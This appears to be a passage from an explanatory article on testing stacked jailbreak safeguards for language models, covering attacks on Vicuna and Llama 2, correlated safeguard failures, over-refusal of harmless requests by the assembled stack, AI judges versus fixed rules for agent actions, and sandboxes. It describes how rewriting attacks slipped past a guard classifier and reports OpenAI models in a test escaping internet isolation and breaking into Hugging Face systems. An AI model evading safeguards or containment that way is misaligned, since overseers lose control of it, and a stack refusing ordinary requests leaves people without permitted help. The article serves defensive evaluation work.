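The rewriting attack was weaker overall because it typically used only 24 prompts for each behaviour, compared with 720 for the genetic attack. That makes its success against the guard more striking. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard flagged the genetic attack's prompts as jailbreaks, whereas the rewriting attack made the request itself look harmless.

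The refusal instruction, by contrast, didn't help against the genetic attack but reduced the rewriting attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. A company that tested only with the genetic attack might have kept the guard and dropped the instruction, losing its best protection against the rewriting attack. This is a good reason to combine different safeguards, although Vicuna refused 39% of harmless requests with this instruction in place.

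In a simpler test, the researchers added the same string of odd text to every harmful request. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 of those prompts but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the genetic attack.

### Three questions about failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that "do these safeguards fail together?" can mean three different things:

- **Same behaviours:** can an attacker get the same harmful answers past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each?
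- **Same inputs:** does a single prompt get past both safeguards?
- **The assembled stack:** how often does an attacker succeed when all the safeguards are running together?

Suppose an attacker wants a model to write a fraudulent email. One prompt gets past a filter and a differently worded one gets past a guard classifier, so both safeguards are vulnerable on this behaviour. But if the guard catches the first prompt and the filter catches the second, neither prompt gets past the pair. The attacker might still find a third prompt that beats both, which would only be revealed by attacking the two safeguards together.

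To get a baseline, the researchers first ran the genetic attack on the unprotected Vicuna three times and compared which behaviours it succeeded on. The average correlation between runs was 0.620, even with no safeguards in place. The attack kept succeeding on many of the same behaviours because some are easier to get from the model than others.

Excluding the guard, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest was only 0.026 above the baseline, and the three comparisons used to set the baseline differed from each other by up to 0.094. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than they would seem without the baseline. The difficulty of each behaviour accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards by one method and 83% by another.

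The safeguards therefore tended to fail on the same behaviours, but the experiment can't show that similarities between the safeguards were the cause. The result is troubling for a company either way, because a behaviour that is easy to get from the unprotected model tends to stay easy to get when several weak safeguards are added.

Pairs that included the guard had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110, but the guard failed too rarely against the genetic attack for this to be good evidence of independence. The method is less informative about stronger safeguards because they produce fewer failures to compare.

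Next, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. Four of the seven safeguards left the model's answer unchanged for at least 770 prompts, while the guard blocked 786.

This is the correlation to use in the formula, but here it mostly showed which safeguards had no effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always testing the unprotected model on the same prompts, which makes inactive safeguards easy to spot.

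Finally, they ran the genetic attack against the safeguards together and compared the result with a prediction from the separate tests. The prediction counted a behaviour as vulnerable only if the attack had succeeded against every safeguard individually.

| Model and stack | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against the best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
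| Vicuna, without the guard | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Llama 2, all seven | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2, without the guard | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

With the guard in place, too few attacks succeeded for the differences to mean much. Without it, both stacks were weaker than predicted. On Vicuna, the attack success rate was about seven percentage points lower with six safeguards together than with the best one alone, compared with the 17 points predicted from the separate tests. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than the stronger of its two safeguards alone.

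Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but randomness in the attack may explain much of it. If two safeguards did nothing, the attack would succeed 74% of the time against each one and against both together. However, separate runs of the attack don't succeed on exactly the same behaviours. With a correlation of 0.620, the formula gives a 67% chance that both runs succeed on a given behaviour, so it would predict that the pair stops some attacks when it stops none. The prediction for the two probes, which blocked none of the genetic attack's successful prompts on Vicuna, was also 67%, and the measured rate was 75%.

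Whatever the cause, testing the safeguards separately made the stack look stronger than it was, and only an attack on the whole stack could show its actual strength.

### How safeguards combine to refuse harmless requests

The separate tests also underestimated the false refusal rate. When the researchers tested the safeguards individually on Vicuna, 60 of the 100 harmless requests drew a refusal from at least one safeguard. The assembled stack refused 83. Random variation in an attack can't explain this gap, because the harmless requests involved no attack and the result was identical in all three runs.

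The stack refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Most of the seven safeguards only decide whether to block something, but the refusal instruction and the perturbation vote change the text the model receives. Together, these two led the model to refuse requests that it would have answered with either one alone.

If the safeguards had refused requests independently, the separate tests would have implied a combined refusal rate of 81%. The prediction was only 60% because the safeguards often refused the same requests, which is the benefit of correlation described earlier. Running them together more than cancelled that benefit, raising the rate above 81%.

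The stack refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, taken from a benchmark designed to expose needless refusals. A real product would never ship with such settings, but a company could make a smaller version of the same mistake by approving each safeguard based on its individual false refusal rate and never measuring the rate for the whole stack.

### What carries over to commercial products

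The success rates themselves don't carry over to commercial models, because Vicuna and Llama 2 are small and old and had much less safety training. Llama 2 was also an awkward test case, because it refused half of the harmless requests before the researchers added any safeguards. The attack also succeeded on so few behaviours that the baseline correlation ranged from 0.171 to 0.504 between runs.

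The study covered jailbreaks in single messages, not prompt injection or long conversations. For most answers, an automated grader decided whether the answer was harmful. One of the researchers reviewed 618 answers, most of which were difficult for the grader to classify, and judged 494 to be harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat higher than reported.

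The lessons about testing are more likely to carry over, because they don't depend on the strength of any one model. A safeguard that stops nearly everything from one attacker may do little against another, as happened in both experiments. A company can't safely multiply rates from separate tests, especially if different attackers produced them. It should attack the finished product and count the harmless requests that the same configuration refuses.

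Using newer models won't necessarily make safeguards more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models judge the same 1,000 items and found the panel was worth only about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to agree on a wrong answer less than once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. This matters for commercial products because AI companies often use their own models to check one another. Some combinations work better than others, though, as Anthropic found when it paired an internal probe with a classifier.

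### Why a sandbox may fail more independently

A classifier and the model it protects both interpret text, so the same convincing story can mislead both. A sandbox enforces its rules regardless of what the text says.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence for this idea, though it tested fixed rules rather than a sandbox. Of its 1,119 sample actions for AI agents, 560 were ones a safeguard should block, such as deleting an important database. Yang had four AI judges read each action and decide whether to allow it, then compared them with 174 fixed rules that matched particular patterns in the action's text.

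| Layers | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

From these figures, the correlation between the two judges' misses was about 0.43, while the rules and the judge failed almost independently. Yang also converts each result into a number of independent layers:

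n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer missed, g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. The two judges in the table were equivalent to 1.3 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. When Yang started with three AI judges, adding the rules caught more of the remaining dangerous actions than adding a fourth judge.

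A layer can fail independently of the others and still miss many dangerous actions. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set involving cloud services and other subjects they didn't target. Yang's data also don't prove that the layers fail independently, and the experiment had no attacker adapting to the safeguards. Someone who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that matched none of them.

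A sandbox should be harder to evade in this way, because it controls which files and servers code can reach, however the command is written. But sandboxes have flaws too, and an attacker can look for one while attacking the model, as CAISI's testers did with OpenAI's agent. A capable agent may also find the flaws itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal security test got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded from this that security controls must be independent of one another.

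Technical controls can depend on each other even when no AI model enforces them. By breaking into Cowork's virtual machine, Armadin also defeated its network filter. Cowork's cloud sessions avoid this weakness by keeping the proxy outside the sandbox.
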